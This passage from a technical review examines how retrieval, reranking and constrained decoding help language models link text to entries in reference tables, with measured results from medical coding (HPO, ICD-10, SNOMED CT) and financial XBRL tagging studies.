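Haffoudhi and colleagues report one case of each kind. On ZESHEL, a collection of mentions from fan wikis, a BM25 search included the right entry for only 68% of mentions, so even a perfect chooser couldn't exceed 68% accuracy. Their system chose correctly 83% of the time when the right entry was included, which implies an overall accuracy of around 56%. On the ESCO skills taxonomy, the embedding search had 95.6% recall, yet the system correctly linked only 43.9% of the mentions that had an entry. The model must have failed to choose the right entry in more than half of the cases where it was available, so improving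 the retriever further would help very little. Switching to the BM25 list, which had 80.8% recall, lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points.

The stages in the formula are not independent, because changing the retriever also changes how hard it is to choose the right candidate. In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) gave one language model, GPT-5.4-mini, candidate lists from three retrievers. The model had to link mentions in nine collections of text to Wikipedia entries, with 16 candidates for each mention.

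| Retriever | Right entry among 16 candidates | Final F1 | F1 divided by recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's own search | 93.3% | 82.2% | 0.88 |
| BM25 over a curated list | 90.4% | 86.3% | 0.95 |
| Trained embedding model | 95.1% | 88.5% | 0.93 |

The last column is a rough estimate of how often the model chose correctly when the right entry was on its list. Wikipedia's search found the right entry more often than BM25 but led to worse answers, apparently because it returned vague results such as disambiguation pages. The embedding model instead returned too many closely related entries. For a mention of the 1996 Asian Cup, its list contained both that tournament and the general entry for the competition, and the language model chose the general one. In several football reports, the model linked "England" to the country even though the national team was on the list.

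### How much of the table to show

A longer candidate list is more likely to contain the right entry, but the benefit shrinks quickly. In Polat and colleagues' tests, BM25 ranked the right entry first for 65.7% of mentions, in the top 8 for 87.2%, and in the top 16 for 90.4%. Every extra candidate also uses tokens and gives the model another chance to pick the wrong entry. The best list length depends on the table, and the next section covers direct tests of this trade-off for phenotype terms.

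One way around the trade-off is to retrieve many candidates quickly and then reorder them with a slower model called a reranker. Verberne and colleagues explain why search engines work this way. An embedding model processes each row once, before the query is known. A cross-encoder, a common type of reranker, processes the query and a row together, which is usually more accurate but far too slow to repeat for every row in a large table.

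Haffoudhi and colleagues retrieved 64 or 200 candidates, reranked them and showed the language model the top ten. Their reranker answers "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate matches the mention, and the score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no":

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Here $z$ is the raw number that the model assigns to each word. The reranker's score is good enough for shortening a list but not for making the final choice. On ZESHEL, when the right entry was available, the top-ranked candidate was right 27% of the time, compared with 83% when a language model made the final choice. The reranker judges candidates one at a time, while the language model can compare them.

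Designers also have to decide how much of each row the system shows the model. Polat and colleagues gave the model an ID, a title and a description, and cut long Wikipedia abstracts to three sentences. For medical findings, a definition would help the model distinguish Hyporeflexia from Hyporeflexia of lower limbs. The model doesn't need cross-references to other code systems, and they might lead it to answer with a code from the wrong table.

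At the other extreme, a system can skip retrieval and show the model every entry. This can be the best option for a schema with a few hundred entries. With a large ontology, the model still has to choose the right term, and in the *MetaHarmonizer* test it often chose the wrong one even though it was shown all of them.

### Looking up before, during or after generation

The six steps above put the lookup before the final answer. *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Béchard and Marquez Ayala (2024), is an early example of this in structured output. They work at ServiceNow, a software company whose customers automate office tasks. A user might ask the software to note the time whenever someone reports an issue and to copy the issue into another table. A language model turns the request into a workflow, a JSON record that lists the steps and any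 database tables involved.

The model can choose from tens of thousands of steps, and customers can add their own, so it often made up steps that didn't exist. To prevent this, the developers trained a small embedding model to match requests to steps and tables. Software now searches with the user's request, puts the closest matches into the prompt, and then asks the language model to write the workflow. Béchard and Marquez Ayala compared language models of four sizes, all trained on the company's workflows, with and without this lookup:

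| Model size (parameters) | Invented steps, without → with | Invented tables, without → with | Overlap with the correct steps, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15.7% → 7.2% | 19.2% → 4.4% | 0.645 → 0.619 |
| 3 billion | 14.0% → 1.7% | 21.4% → 3.0% | 0.648 → 0.641 |
| 7 billion | 13.7% → 1.9% | 20.6% → 4.2% | 0.669 → 0.672 |
| 15.5 billion | 16.0% → 4.0% | 19.4% → 1.6% | 0.662 → 0.667 |

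The lookup removed most of the invented values, but the models' accuracy on steps barely changed (last column). They did get better at choosing the trigger, the event that starts a workflow. The 7-billion-parameter model got the trigger exactly right 66% of the time with the lookup and 55% without it.

The retriever probably contributed to the flat scores. Its top 15 results included only 74% of the steps that a workflow needed. The language model had no practice with incomplete lists of suggestions, because the lists it saw in training were always complete, apart from the most common steps, which it was supposed to memorise. Training the retriever on the company's own data had raised its recall from 43% to 74%. Without that training, an embedding model with over 40 times as many parameters reached 56%.

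The lookup also worked for steps that were absent from the language model's training data. Such steps made up 76% of those in one customer's workflows, and the 7-billion-parameter model invented only 2% of the steps it wrote. It did worse on that customer's tables, inventing 15% of those it wrote. The main advantage of lookup over training the reference table into the model is that a new customer needs a new index rather than a new model.

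If a system searches only once, at the start, that search has to retrieve everything the answer will need. *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025) describes a later version of the ServiceNow system that retrieves in stages. The language model first writes an outline using retrieved step names, then fills in each step in a separate call using retrieved table names, column names and values. A workflow with five steps can therefore take six calls.

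With a tool call, the model controls the search. It writes a search request, software runs it, and the model continues with the results. If none of the candidates fits, the model can search again with different words, which makes it more likely to find the right entry. But unless the developer requires a search, the model may skip it and write a code from memory.

After the model has answered, validation software can check every code against the table, so no invented value needs to reach the record. If a code isn't in the table, the software can leave the field empty, ask the model again, or substitute the most similar valid value. Substitution is reasonable for a misspelled name but dangerous for a number, because an invented identifier one digit away from HP:0002608, the code for celiac disease, would be replaced with that code. A better check is to ask the model for both the name and the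 identifier and compare the pair with the table. This catches the common error in which the name is right but the identifier belongs to something else.

| Method | Invented values | Wrong-entry errors | Unsupported values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup before generation | Fewer | Fewer, if the right entry is on the list | Little effect, and a list may encourage the model to fill more fields |
| Tool call during generation | Fewer, if the model searches | Fewer, with a second chance if the first search fails | Little effect |
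| Membership check afterwards | Catches all of them | No effect | No effect |
| Constrained decoding | Rules them out | No direct protection | No effect, unless an empty answer is possible |

None of these reliably catches a value that the document doesn't support, such as a seizure code extracted from "no history of seizures". Catching such errors requires comparing each value with the document, for example by using a second model call to look for supporting evidence.

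### Blocking codes that are not in the table

Constrained decoding blocks tokens as the model writes, ruling out at each step any token that would break a grammar or produce a value outside a permitted list. For a list of codes, software first arranges the codes in a prefix tree, where codes that begin the same way share a branch.

Take a permitted list of four HPO identifiers: 0001250 (Seizure), 0001265 (Hyporeflexia), 0001337 (Tremor) and 0001347 (Hyperreflexia). With Llama 3.1's tokenizer, the tree allows these continuations:

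| Written so far | Permitted next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 000 |
| 000 | 125, 126, 133 or 134 |
| 000 126 | 5 |
| 000 126 5 | End of code |

Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, write the rule as follows. If $p$ is the model's normal probability for the next token $y_t$ and $A$ is the set of tokens that the tree permits after the text so far, the constrained probability is:

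$$p_c(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[y_t \in A(y_{<t})]}{Z(y_{<t})}$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, and $Z$ rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In practice, as *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) explains, software sets the log-probability of each blocked token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. Every complete path through the tree is a real code, so the model can't output an invented one.

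The model can still output the wrong code. Suppose the note mentions diminished reflexes, and after 000 the model gives a probability of 0.4 to 127, 0.3 to 134 and 0.2 to 126. The other 0.1 goes to tokens that aren't in the tree. Without the mask, the model would most likely write 127 and produce a code that isn't on the list. The mask removes that option, and rescaling gives 134 a probability of 0.6 and 126 a probability of 0.4. The most likely output is now HP:0001347, Hyperreflexia. The constraint has replaced an invented code with a real code for the opposite finding, so a membership check would no longer catch the error.

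*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses a subtler problem. The mask checks whether a token can lead to some valid code, but not how likely the model is to finish one from there. For example, a model might start 60% of its answers with prefix A and 40% with prefix B. If a tenth of the A answers and nine tenths of the B answers are valid codes, only 14% of the valid answers (6 out of every 42) start with A. A token-by-token mask would still start 60% of answers with A, then force each of them into a valid ending to which the model assigned low probability.

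Constrained decoding works better when the permitted strings are meaningful. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (2020), which introduced this use of prefix trees for linking, had a model write Wikipedia titles instead of ID numbers. The equivalent for a medical table is to constrain the model to preferred names and let software look up the codes. *WebIE* (2023) added the option of an empty answer at the first step, because otherwise the model has to return something even when the text contains nothing to extract.

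Large tables used to be an obstacle. Xu and Bouyarmane report that OpenAI's structured outputs accept at most 1,000 permitted values and that Google's Gemini fails at around 120. Their method works out the permitted tokens for every point in the tree in advance, and prepares a list of 100,000 values in under a tenth of a second.

Their accuracy results show that valid answers can still be wrong. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had to sort customers' questions to a bank into about 77 categories. Without constraints, 6.6% of its answers were valid categories and 4.8% were correct. With constraints, every answer was valid, but only 24.8% were correct. On the full list of 74,719 US diagnosis codes, accuracy was 0% with or without constraints.

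Constrained decoding gave the best accuracy in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were stronger models that already gave valid answers most of the time. For example, it lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy from 87.6% to 83.0% on a set of 150 categories. Some models did much better when they could reason freely first and only the final answer was constrained. On one set of question types, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 41.6% to 63.1%.

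Constraining the form of a record has similarly mixed effects. *Evaluating Structured Decoding for Text-to-Table Generation* (Oestreich and Müller, 2025) tested 12 open-weight models on turning text into tables, with and without a schema that the decoder enforced. For team statistics from basketball reports, the schema raised Qwen2.5-32B's F1 on individual cells from 0.62 to 0.97. For short restaurant descriptions, it lowered the same model's score from 0.88 to 0.73, and 10 of the 12 models did worse with it.

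Béchard and Marquez Ayala point out that, in their workflows, a grammar can guarantee that a step exists but adds no information about which steps the user needs. Retrieval provides that information, so the two methods work well together. If the permitted list contains only the retrieved candidates and an option for "none", the tree is tiny and software can rebuild it for each mention. The model then can't invent a code or choose one from a distant part of the table. But if retrieval misses the right code, the model can't produce it from memory either.

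### A clinical test with a short and a long schema

*MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026* (Karim and Uzuner, May 2026) combined several of these methods to extract observations from synthetic transcripts of nurses' assessments. The schema has 193 observations, such as oxygen saturation, mobility and nausea. Most have a fixed set of permitted values, and the rest take a number or free text. The transcripts average 192 words and about 13 observations, and the test set has 199 transcripts.

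For each new transcript, the system retrieves similar transcripts from the training set, rather than rows from a reference table, and puts them in the prompt with their correct answers. It ranks them mainly by the cosine similarity of the transcripts (70% of the score), and also by similar observations (25%) and shared words (5%). The best setup used 30 examples.

The prompt also contains either the full schema or a pruned one. To prune the schema, software keeps observations whose names resemble the transcript in wording or meaning, those that appear in the retrieved examples, and a few very common ones. The model writes only an identifier and a value for each observation. Software then adds the name and type from the schema, deletes any identifier the schema doesn't contain, and checks the values.

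| Setup | Llama-4 precision | Llama-4 recall | Llama-4 F1 | GPT-5.2 precision | GPT-5.2 recall | GPT-5.2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, full schema | 72.9% | 52.8% | 61.3% | 82.0% | 73.2% | 77.3% |
| No examples, pruned schema | 74.6% | 64.0% | 68.9% | 69.8% | 83.6% | 76.1% |
| Examples, full schema | 77.2% | 68.2% | 72.5% | 78.6% | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Examples, pruned schema | 78.6% | 68.5% | 73.2% | 81.7% | 73.5% | 77.4% |

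Examples helped both models in every comparison, but they helped Llama-4-Scout, the smaller open-weight model, more. Pruning the schema raised Llama-4-Scout's score by 7.6 points without examples but only 0.7 with them. GPT-5.2 did better with the full schema, with or without examples. The two models used different embedding models to find examples, so the gap between their results isn't due to the language models alone.

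Karim and Uzuner suggest that a pruned schema acts like a checklist, encouraging GPT-5.2 to report observations on weak evidence. That fits the results without examples, where pruning raised recall by 10 points and cut precision by 12, but not the results with examples, where pruning had the reverse effect and recall fell by more than 8 points. With examples, GPT-5.2 may have left out observations because they were missing from the pruned schema, but the study doesn't settle this.

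One experiment added a second pass, in which GPT-5.2 reviewed its own answers against the transcript and schema to remove unsupported items and add missing ones. F1 rose from 80.27% to 80.36%, too small a gain to justify doubling the number of model calls.

This best version still made errors that a membership check doesn't catch, with 608 incorrect outputs and 485 misses. None of the incorrect outputs had an invented identifier, because the software had already deleted those. In 498 of the 608, the observation was real but didn't appear in the reference answer for that transcript. In the other 110, the observation was right but the value was wrong. Among the misses, the model had left out the observation in 382 cases and given the wrong value in 103.

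Some of the extra observations may be reasonable readings of the transcript. The model produced 61 incorrect outputs for "Secondary diagnosis", a field that the human annotators used only three times in the test set. The scoring was also strict about free text. "Pain description" appears 12 times in the reference answers, and no output matched any of them word for word.

Many of the errors came from formatting. Some reference answers had identifiers with a leading zero, such as 03, where the system wrote 3. This mismatch accounted for 159 of the incorrect outputs and 147 of the misses. If those answers were otherwise right, fixing the format would raise F1 from 80% to about 86%, a much larger gain than the second pass gave. Software should store and compare identifiers as text, because treating them as numbers can turn HP:0001265 into 1265.

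## How much does lookup help with medical terms and codes?

Lookup clearly improves accuracy on isolated medical terms. In whole hospital records it removes almost all invented codes, but it's much less clear how often the remaining codes are right.

### Isolated terms

Hier and colleagues ran the most informative test of this kind. GPT-3.5-Turbo first pulled 2,023 signs and symptoms from descriptions of 236 neurogenetic diseases in OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders. An expert discarded 203 of them as malformed. Each system then had to give the HPO name and identifier for the other 1,820, seeing each term alone, without the sentence it came from.

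The lookup used BioBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical papers, to turn every HPO name and synonym into a vector. Software then put the 20 closest names and their identifiers into the prompt, and the language model picked one.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Closest name by general-purpose embeddings (spaCy) | 46% |
| Closest name by BioBERT embeddings | 69% |
| Doc2Hpo, an existing tool that matches strings | 63% |
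| GPT-4o mini, no table | 12% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, no table | 51% |
| GPT-4o, no table | 62% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with 20 candidates | 88% |
| GPT-4o with 20 candidates | 85% |

Combining the search with the language model worked much better than using either alone. BioBERT's closest match for "absent ankle jerks" was "Absent knee jerk reflex", with a similarity of 0.96, but GPT-3.5-Turbo chose "Absent ankle reflexes", at 0.95. For "pale fundi", which refers to the back of the eye, the closest match was "Pale eyelashes", but the model chose "Depigmented fundus". The embeddings could get the right entry onto the list but often didn't rank it first. In tests with up to 50 candidates, accuracy rose until the list reached 20 and then levelled off.

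GPT-4o's 11-point lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo disappeared once both had candidates. This makes sense if the lead came mostly from remembering more identifiers.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's 3-point lead with candidates doesn't mean much, because the experts who decided whether each answer meant the same as the original term took GPT-3.5-Turbo's own verdict into account.

Discarding terms makes the scores look better than they would in practice. Some of the discarded terms were hopeless, such as "legs and arms", but clinicians do write phrases like "jerky voice" and "intrusive square wave jerks" (a type of involuntary eye movement). If all 203 discarded terms had counted as failures for every system, GPT-4o would have scored about 56% without the table and about 76% with it. The exclusion therefore affects the scores more than it affects the gain from using the table.

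The terms were also fairly easy to recall. GPT-4o linked 62% of them from memory, compared with 8.8% when Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi tested it on the whole HPO. Lookup would probably help more with rarer terms, since the retriever doesn't depend on how often an identifier appears in print.

An older experiment found a far larger gain, mainly because of how it chose its questions. *Enhancing the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Medical Coding* (Kwan, Chen and Cheung, 2026) reports a June 2024 test in which lookup raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 6% to 100%. The researchers drew 100 entries at random from the official list for ICD-10-CM, the US version of ICD-10, and used each entry's description as the query. A retriever searched an index of codes and descriptions and gave the model the top 15 matches.

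*Large Language Models are good medical coders*, a 2024 preprint, acknowledged that the inputs were simplified. One query was "Open bite of unspecified thumb with damage to nail, sequela", which few doctors would write. It nearly repeats the row the system had to find, so an ordinary text search would probably have worked too.

The 6% baseline is also unusually low. ICD-10-CM has separate codes for many combinations of injury, body part and stage of treatment, and 12 of the 14 examples in the paper are injuries, poisonings or complications. In *Developing an ICD-10 Coding Assistant*, Puts (2025) gave GPT-4 the official descriptions of 100 codes that occur in a set of clinical cases, and the model got 47% right without lookup. Some of the difference comes from the stronger model, but codes that occur in actual cases are probably also easier to recall.

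Newer work still shows that a model can have the right diagnosis and write the wrong code. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), a model could ask a simulated source unlimited questions. The source had the official description of every correct code but couldn't reveal the codes. The model's F1 on synthetic notes was only 44%, largely because it wrote codes that were close but wrong. A system that searched an index of descriptions scored higher, but the notes spelled out the diagnoses word for word, which is the easiest case for lookup.

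### Whole discharge summaries

Real records are harder because the system also has to find the mentions, and many of them are abbreviations. Born and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified US hospital records. Their dataset has 272 summaries, of which 68 were for testing. Those 68 contain 24,087 labelled mentions, or about 350 each. Each model worked in four set-ups:

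| Set-up | What the model receives | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Given mentions | The note and the position of every mention | A SNOMED CT code for each |
| Exact positions | The note | Each mention, its character positions and its code |
| Quoted mentions | The note | Each mention in quotation, which occurrence it is, and its code |
| Lookup | The note, then five candidates per mention | The quoted mentions, then a choice from each list |

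The second set-up partly tests character counting, which language models do badly. The fairest comparison for lookup is therefore the quoted-mentions set-up, where the model identifies text in the same way but writes the codes from memory.

Lookup almost eliminated invented codes:

| Share of outputs that are invented codes | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given mentions | 14.3% | 13.6% | 19.3% |
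| Exact positions | 12.2% | 13.6% | 18.8% |
| Quoted mentions | 13.6% | 10.9% | 17.8% |
| Lookup | 0% | 0.003% | 0.003% |

The last two figures each represent one invented code, the first for "leptomeningeal enhancement" and the second for "foot drop". Numbering the candidates or checking each answer against the list would have prevented both errors.

Some lookup systems accept a greater risk of invented codes. *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models* describes one that corrects codes after extraction but, to avoid introducing new errors, keeps the model's original code if the closest candidate has a similarity below 0.9. However, when a mention resembles nothing in the table, the model may also be unlikely to remember its code, so the original code may be invented.

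Born and colleagues conclude that about a third of the erroneous codes break SNOMED CT's format rules. Their tables imply a much higher share, between 96% and 99% of the distinct invented codes. For example, with Sonnet and exact positions, 55.0% of distinct codes were invented and 54.5% were malformed. In most set-ups, over 99% of the format errors were wrong check digits, so a short program could reject nearly all of these codes without looking them up. Random digits would fail the check about nine times in ten, so the higher failure rate here suggests that many invented codes were real ones with a digit wrong, an error check digits are meant to catch.

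A check digit can't detect a retired code. Without lookup, 3.6% to 4.7% of distinct codes were retired, compared with about 0.6% with lookup. The retired codes that still appeared with lookup presumably came from the index itself.

Lookup also can't detect when a current code is wrong for the text. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* reports that nonexistent codes and misused real codes were about equally common when GPT-5 coded brain tumour operations. Adding context to the prompt reduced these errors, and general coding rules seemed to help more than example sentences.

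In the discharge summaries, the phrases most likely to get an invented code were mostly abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV, MCH, RDW and WBC. When models found the mentions themselves, 50% to 81% of the 100 phrases with the most invented codes also appeared in the reference labels with a real code, so a lack of valid codes doesn't fully explain the invented ones.

Born and colleagues call it paradoxical that models invented more codes when they were given the correct mentions. The increase was only one to three points per output compared with quoted mentions, and the prompts may explain it. A model that finds its own mentions can leave out those it can't code, but the prompt that supplied the mentions required a code for every one.

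### Did lookup make the codes less accurate?

Although Born and colleagues focus on hallucinated codes, they also conclude that lookup severely limits recall. F1 does fall sharply, but the other two accuracy measures rise:

| Quoted mentions → lookup | F1 | Character overlap | Overlap with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55.4% → 18.7% | 5.4% → 11.7% | 25.5% → 41.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 61.2% → 22.6% | 9.0% → 14.6% | 27.3% → 45.4% |
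| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% → 22.1% | 4.8% → 14.1% | 17.1% → 43.1% |

Character overlap compares the stretches of text that the system and the reference assign to the same code. If $P_c$ is the set of characters that the system labels with code $c$, and $G_c$ is the set that the reference labels with it, then:

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{|P_c \cap G_c|}{|P_c \cup G_c|}$$

Suppose the reference assigns the code for hyporeflexia to all 19 characters of "diminished reflexes", and the system assigns it only to the 8 characters of "reflexes". The overlap score is 8/19, or 0.42. The study averages these scores over codes.

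F1 and overlap should broadly agree, because both fall with every wrong or missing code. If all mentions had the same length and the scores pooled every case, one would determine the other:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN} = \frac{F1}{2-F1}$$

That gives a rough check on the published figures. The table includes two systems that don't use a general-purpose language model: the authors' commercial engine and KIRI, a dictionary-based system that won an earlier SNOMED CT competition.

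| System | F1 | Overlap implied by F1 | Reported overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial engine | 90% | 82% | 78% |
| KIRI | 78% | 63% | 50% |
| Three language models, lookup | 19–23% | 10–13% | 12–15% |
| Three language models, quoted mentions | 44–61% | 28–44% | 5–9% |

Only the last row differs greatly from the others. Its F1 scores may measure something easier, such as whether the model found the mention, whether or not it assigned the right code. The paper's discussion uses recall in this sense, to mean the share of mentions the model found.

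A second reason to doubt those scores is that both models appeared to code more mentions correctly when they also had to find them, which is hard to explain. GPT-5.2's recall was 45% with quoted mentions, but it coded only 30% correctly when it received every mention. For Opus, the figures were 55% and 45%.

Averaging may explain part of the mismatch, since a code that appears only in the model's output can lower the average overlap. But the precision figures imply that lookup produced more wrong outputs, and lookup's F1 and overlap still agree. So the fall in F1 is weak evidence that lookup made the codes worse, and the overlap scores suggest it made them somewhat better.

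The lookup results were still poor, partly because the models returned far more mentions, which has little to do with the search. Precision and recall together imply 1.3 to 1.5 outputs per reference label with lookup, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for quoted mentions. The prompts also asked for medications, which the reference labels exclude, so even a correctly coded drug would count as an error.

The short candidate list probably lowered accuracy noticeably. Hier and colleagues needed 20 candidates to reach their best accuracy on the HPO, and SNOMED CT is many times larger. Born and colleagues chose five to keep already long prompts manageable, and say they weren't trying to optimise retrieval. They don't report how often the right entry was among the five, which would show how much accuracy was lost in retrieval.

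The index was also a poor match for hospital notes because it contained only fully specified names, such as "Blood urea nitrogen measurement (procedure)", while the query was the bare mention, such as "UreaN". Synonyms might have linked the two. *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* recommends indexing descriptions, synonyms and relations, and restricting the language model to valid candidates.

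Other systems change the query before searching. *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* describes one that expands abbreviations using labels such as the hospital department. *Neighborhood-Aware Dual Biomedical Entity Linking* (2026) indexes every synonym and combines three vectors into one query:

$$\mathbf{q} = w_m\,\phi(m) + w_s\,\phi(s) + w_h\,\phi(h), \qquad w_m + w_s + w_h = 1$$

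Here $\phi$ turns text into a vector, $m$ is the mention, $s$ is a standard name that a language model suggests, and $h$ is a broader category. If $m$ is "MCV", $s$ might be "mean corpuscular volume" and $h$ might be "red blood cell measurement". If the abbreviation's vector is uninformative, the vectors for $s$ and $h$ can still move the search to the right part of the table.

The reference labels are another problem. Born and colleagues relabelled the summaries with their company's commercial engine and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to remove 13% of the engine's labels. They then merged the rest with the original human labels, keeping the new label where the two overlapped. For one creatinine result, this changed "Creatinine measurement" to "Creatinine measurement, serum", so a system that gave the original answer would now be marked wrong.

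The authors acknowledge that this favours their engine, and they exclude it from the fair comparisons. KIRI also had an advantage because they retrained it on labels made in the same way. The relabelling probably lowers the scores of all the language models, but it doesn't readily explain a difference between scores with and without lookup.

Partial credit scores how similar the chosen entry's embedding is to the correct one, so near misses are penalised less. Lookup did much better on this measure, scoring 41% to 45%. However, the study used the same kind of embeddings to retrieve the candidates, so the measure may favour answers found by embedding search.

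A cleaner experiment would give the models the correct mentions as well as a candidate list. That would separate the effect of lookup on linking from its effect on how many mentions the models report.

### Searching past visits instead of the code table

A lookup system can also search records that people have already coded. Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* describes a test of nine models on 500 emergency department visits. Each model read the physician's note and described the main diagnosis in words. Software then found 10 similar descriptions in a database of more than a million hospital records and noted how often each diagnosis occurred. The model used this information to choose a final description and code.

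Emergency physicians and two AI systems judged the codes and weren't told whether a doctor or a model had assigned them. The models did better with retrieval than without it, and in many cases better than the doctors. Small open-source models also performed well. Mount Sinai's announcement doesn't give the size of the gain.

The frequencies are useful because many ICD codes are rare. If two descriptions fit a note equally well, the one the hospital uses every day is the better guess. But a system that relies on past records also repeats past coding habits, can't suggest a code that nobody has used, and does worse on rarely used codes. In the SNOMED CT recommendation study, which also searched past notes, the right code was in the top ten only 8% of the time if it appeared in one or two of those notes, compared with 33% overall.

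The task was also much narrower than coding a discharge summary, because it involved only one primary diagnosis per visit and only patients who went home. The physicians' weak performance also suggests that studies using routinely assigned codes as the correct answers may mark some good answers as wrong.

### Where the right code gets lost

Two further studies measured each stage separately, which makes it easier to tell whether errors come from the search or the choice. *Generalizable and Scalable Multistage Biomedical Concept Normalization Leveraging Large Language Models* (Dobbins, 2024) linked 5,523 already marked mentions of diseases and conditions in biomedical abstracts to the UMLS, which brings many medical vocabularies together under shared identifiers.

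A language model first suggested up to three other phrasings of each mention. An existing search tool looked up the original and the new phrasings, and the language model then removed unsuitable candidates. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, precision and recall changed as follows:

| Search tool | Search alone | With extra phrasings | After removing candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMapLite | 32% / 67% | 11% / 79% | 38% / 76% |
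| QuickUMLS | 22% / 49% | 8% / 66% | 31% / 64% |
| BM25 | 18% / 78% | 13% / 85% | 26% / 81% |

The extra phrasings found more of the right entries but added many wrong ones. The second step removed enough of the wrong entries to raise precision above its original level, and lowered recall by only three or four points. This supports searching widely and then letting the model choose. The study measures how much a language model adds to lookup, but it did not test a model without a search tool, so the benefit of lookup itself remains unknown.

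Vicuna, a small open-weight model, was stricter. With BM25, it raised precision to 35% but lowered recall from 82% to 74%, discarding about one in ten of the correct entries it had. Always keeping the first search result, even if the model rejected it, brought recall back up to 79%.

Dobbins also compared ways for Vicuna to answer when it saw all the candidates together. On a score that favours recall, Vicuna did 0.2 to 2.8 points better when it wrote the chosen identifiers than when it wrote their positions in the list. Dobbins had expected the opposite. Answering with list positions may therefore slightly reduce accuracy for some models, even though it prevents invented codes.

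BM25 had the highest recall even though its index contained only preferred names, so a names-only index isn't always a serious handicap. This limitation probably matters less in research abstracts, which tend to spell terms out, than in discharge summaries full of abbreviations like "Plt" and "AnGap". The published version, Dobbins (2025), added an embedding search, which had 72% recall on its own and also improved when combined with a language model.

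Even the best precision in these experiments was below 50%. Dobbins accepts this because a researcher looking for patients with heart failure can search for the heart failure code and ignore the others. But in an individual patient's record, each extra code is a false finding.

Puts tested a longer process on 1,000 Spanish clinical cases with ICD-10 codes. A trained model found the key word in each diagnosis or procedure, and GPT-4 expanded it to the full supporting phrase. GPT-4 then wrote a description in the style of the code table, software retrieved the 50 closest official descriptions, and GPT-4 chose one. To see where errors entered, Puts calculated the score after each stage as if everything later had gone perfectly:

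| Last stage completed | F1 |
|---|---|
| Find the key word | 0.824 |
| Expand it to the supporting phrase | 0.509 |
| Retrieve the right code among 50 | 0.378 |
| Choose the right code | 0.305 |

The best existing system scored 0.633. The largest loss with lookup came before the search, because GPT-4 often marked the wrong stretch of text and the scoring requires the right supporting text as well as the right code. Retrieval then removed about a quarter of the remaining score, and the final choice about a fifth.

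Even with such a long candidate list, retrieval missed many diagnosis codes. In a sample of 25 cases, it missed 42% when searching with the original words and 37% when searching with GPT-4's descriptions. So a longer list alone might not have been enough to fix the SNOMED CT system.

For procedures, the failure rates were 76% and 72%, partly because more than half of the procedure annotations in the test set used shortened codes that had no official description. A search of descriptions couldn't find them.

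Some diagnosis codes have descriptions that don't resemble what doctors write. Puts gives the example of "lower limb weakness", which has to be coded as "Other malaise". Human coders avoid this by starting with ICD's alphabetical index, which also includes synonyms and diseases named after people. For example, they look up "cirrhosis", then "liver", then "alcoholic", find K70.30, and check it in the main table. Puts recommends using the index for lookup instead of the descriptions. *Code Like Humans* (2025) describes a system that does this, with separate language model agents to find the evidence, search the index, check the code hierarchy and apply the coding rules.

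## How much does lookup help with financial reports and product datasheets?

Lookup has less to search with in financial reports than in most medical text. A clinical note usually describes the finding in words, even if they differ from those in the reference table, but a number in a company's accounts may have no description of its own. If a cell contains only "121", the reader has to work out what it measures from the row, the column and the rest of the page. With product datasheets, the problem is that manufacturers use their own names and formats for the same technical properties. Earlier records from the same manufacturer can serve as the reference in that case.

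### From a number to an accounting tag

Companies that file annual reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission tag the numbers in them so that software can compare companies. The tags are in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) format and come from the US-GAAP taxonomy, a reference table of concepts from US accounting rules. Each concept has a readable name, such as us-gaap:AssetsCurrent, a definition, and links to related concepts.

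*FinTagging* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models can tag the numbers in financial reports. Its benchmark uses 142 annual reports from 2023 to 2025, which contain 261,457 tagged numbers. The correct answers are the companies' own tags, apart from corrections that reviewers made in a sample. For each number, a system has to choose one of five data types (money, percentage, shares, amount per share or count) and one of 17,688 concepts. (One calculation in the paper implies 17,388.) Only 3,953 of the concepts occur in the reports, but the system isn't given that shorter list.

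One of the reports mentions restricted cash, which is money that a company can't freely spend. It puts $31 million of this under other current assets and $121 million under other non-current assets. Suppose the second figure were in a table, in a row labelled "Restricted cash in other non-current assets". The system would tag it as follows:

1. The language model reads the table and outputs "121" with the type "money". It leaves out "million", because the benchmark wants the number as printed.
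2. Software turns the table row into a line of text that pairs each heading with its value. This line, the number and its type form the query.
3. An embedding search compares the query with every concept in the taxonomy and returns the 200 closest.
4. The language model reads the query and the 200 tags, and picks one. The right answer is RestrictedCashAndCashEquivalentsNoncurrent.

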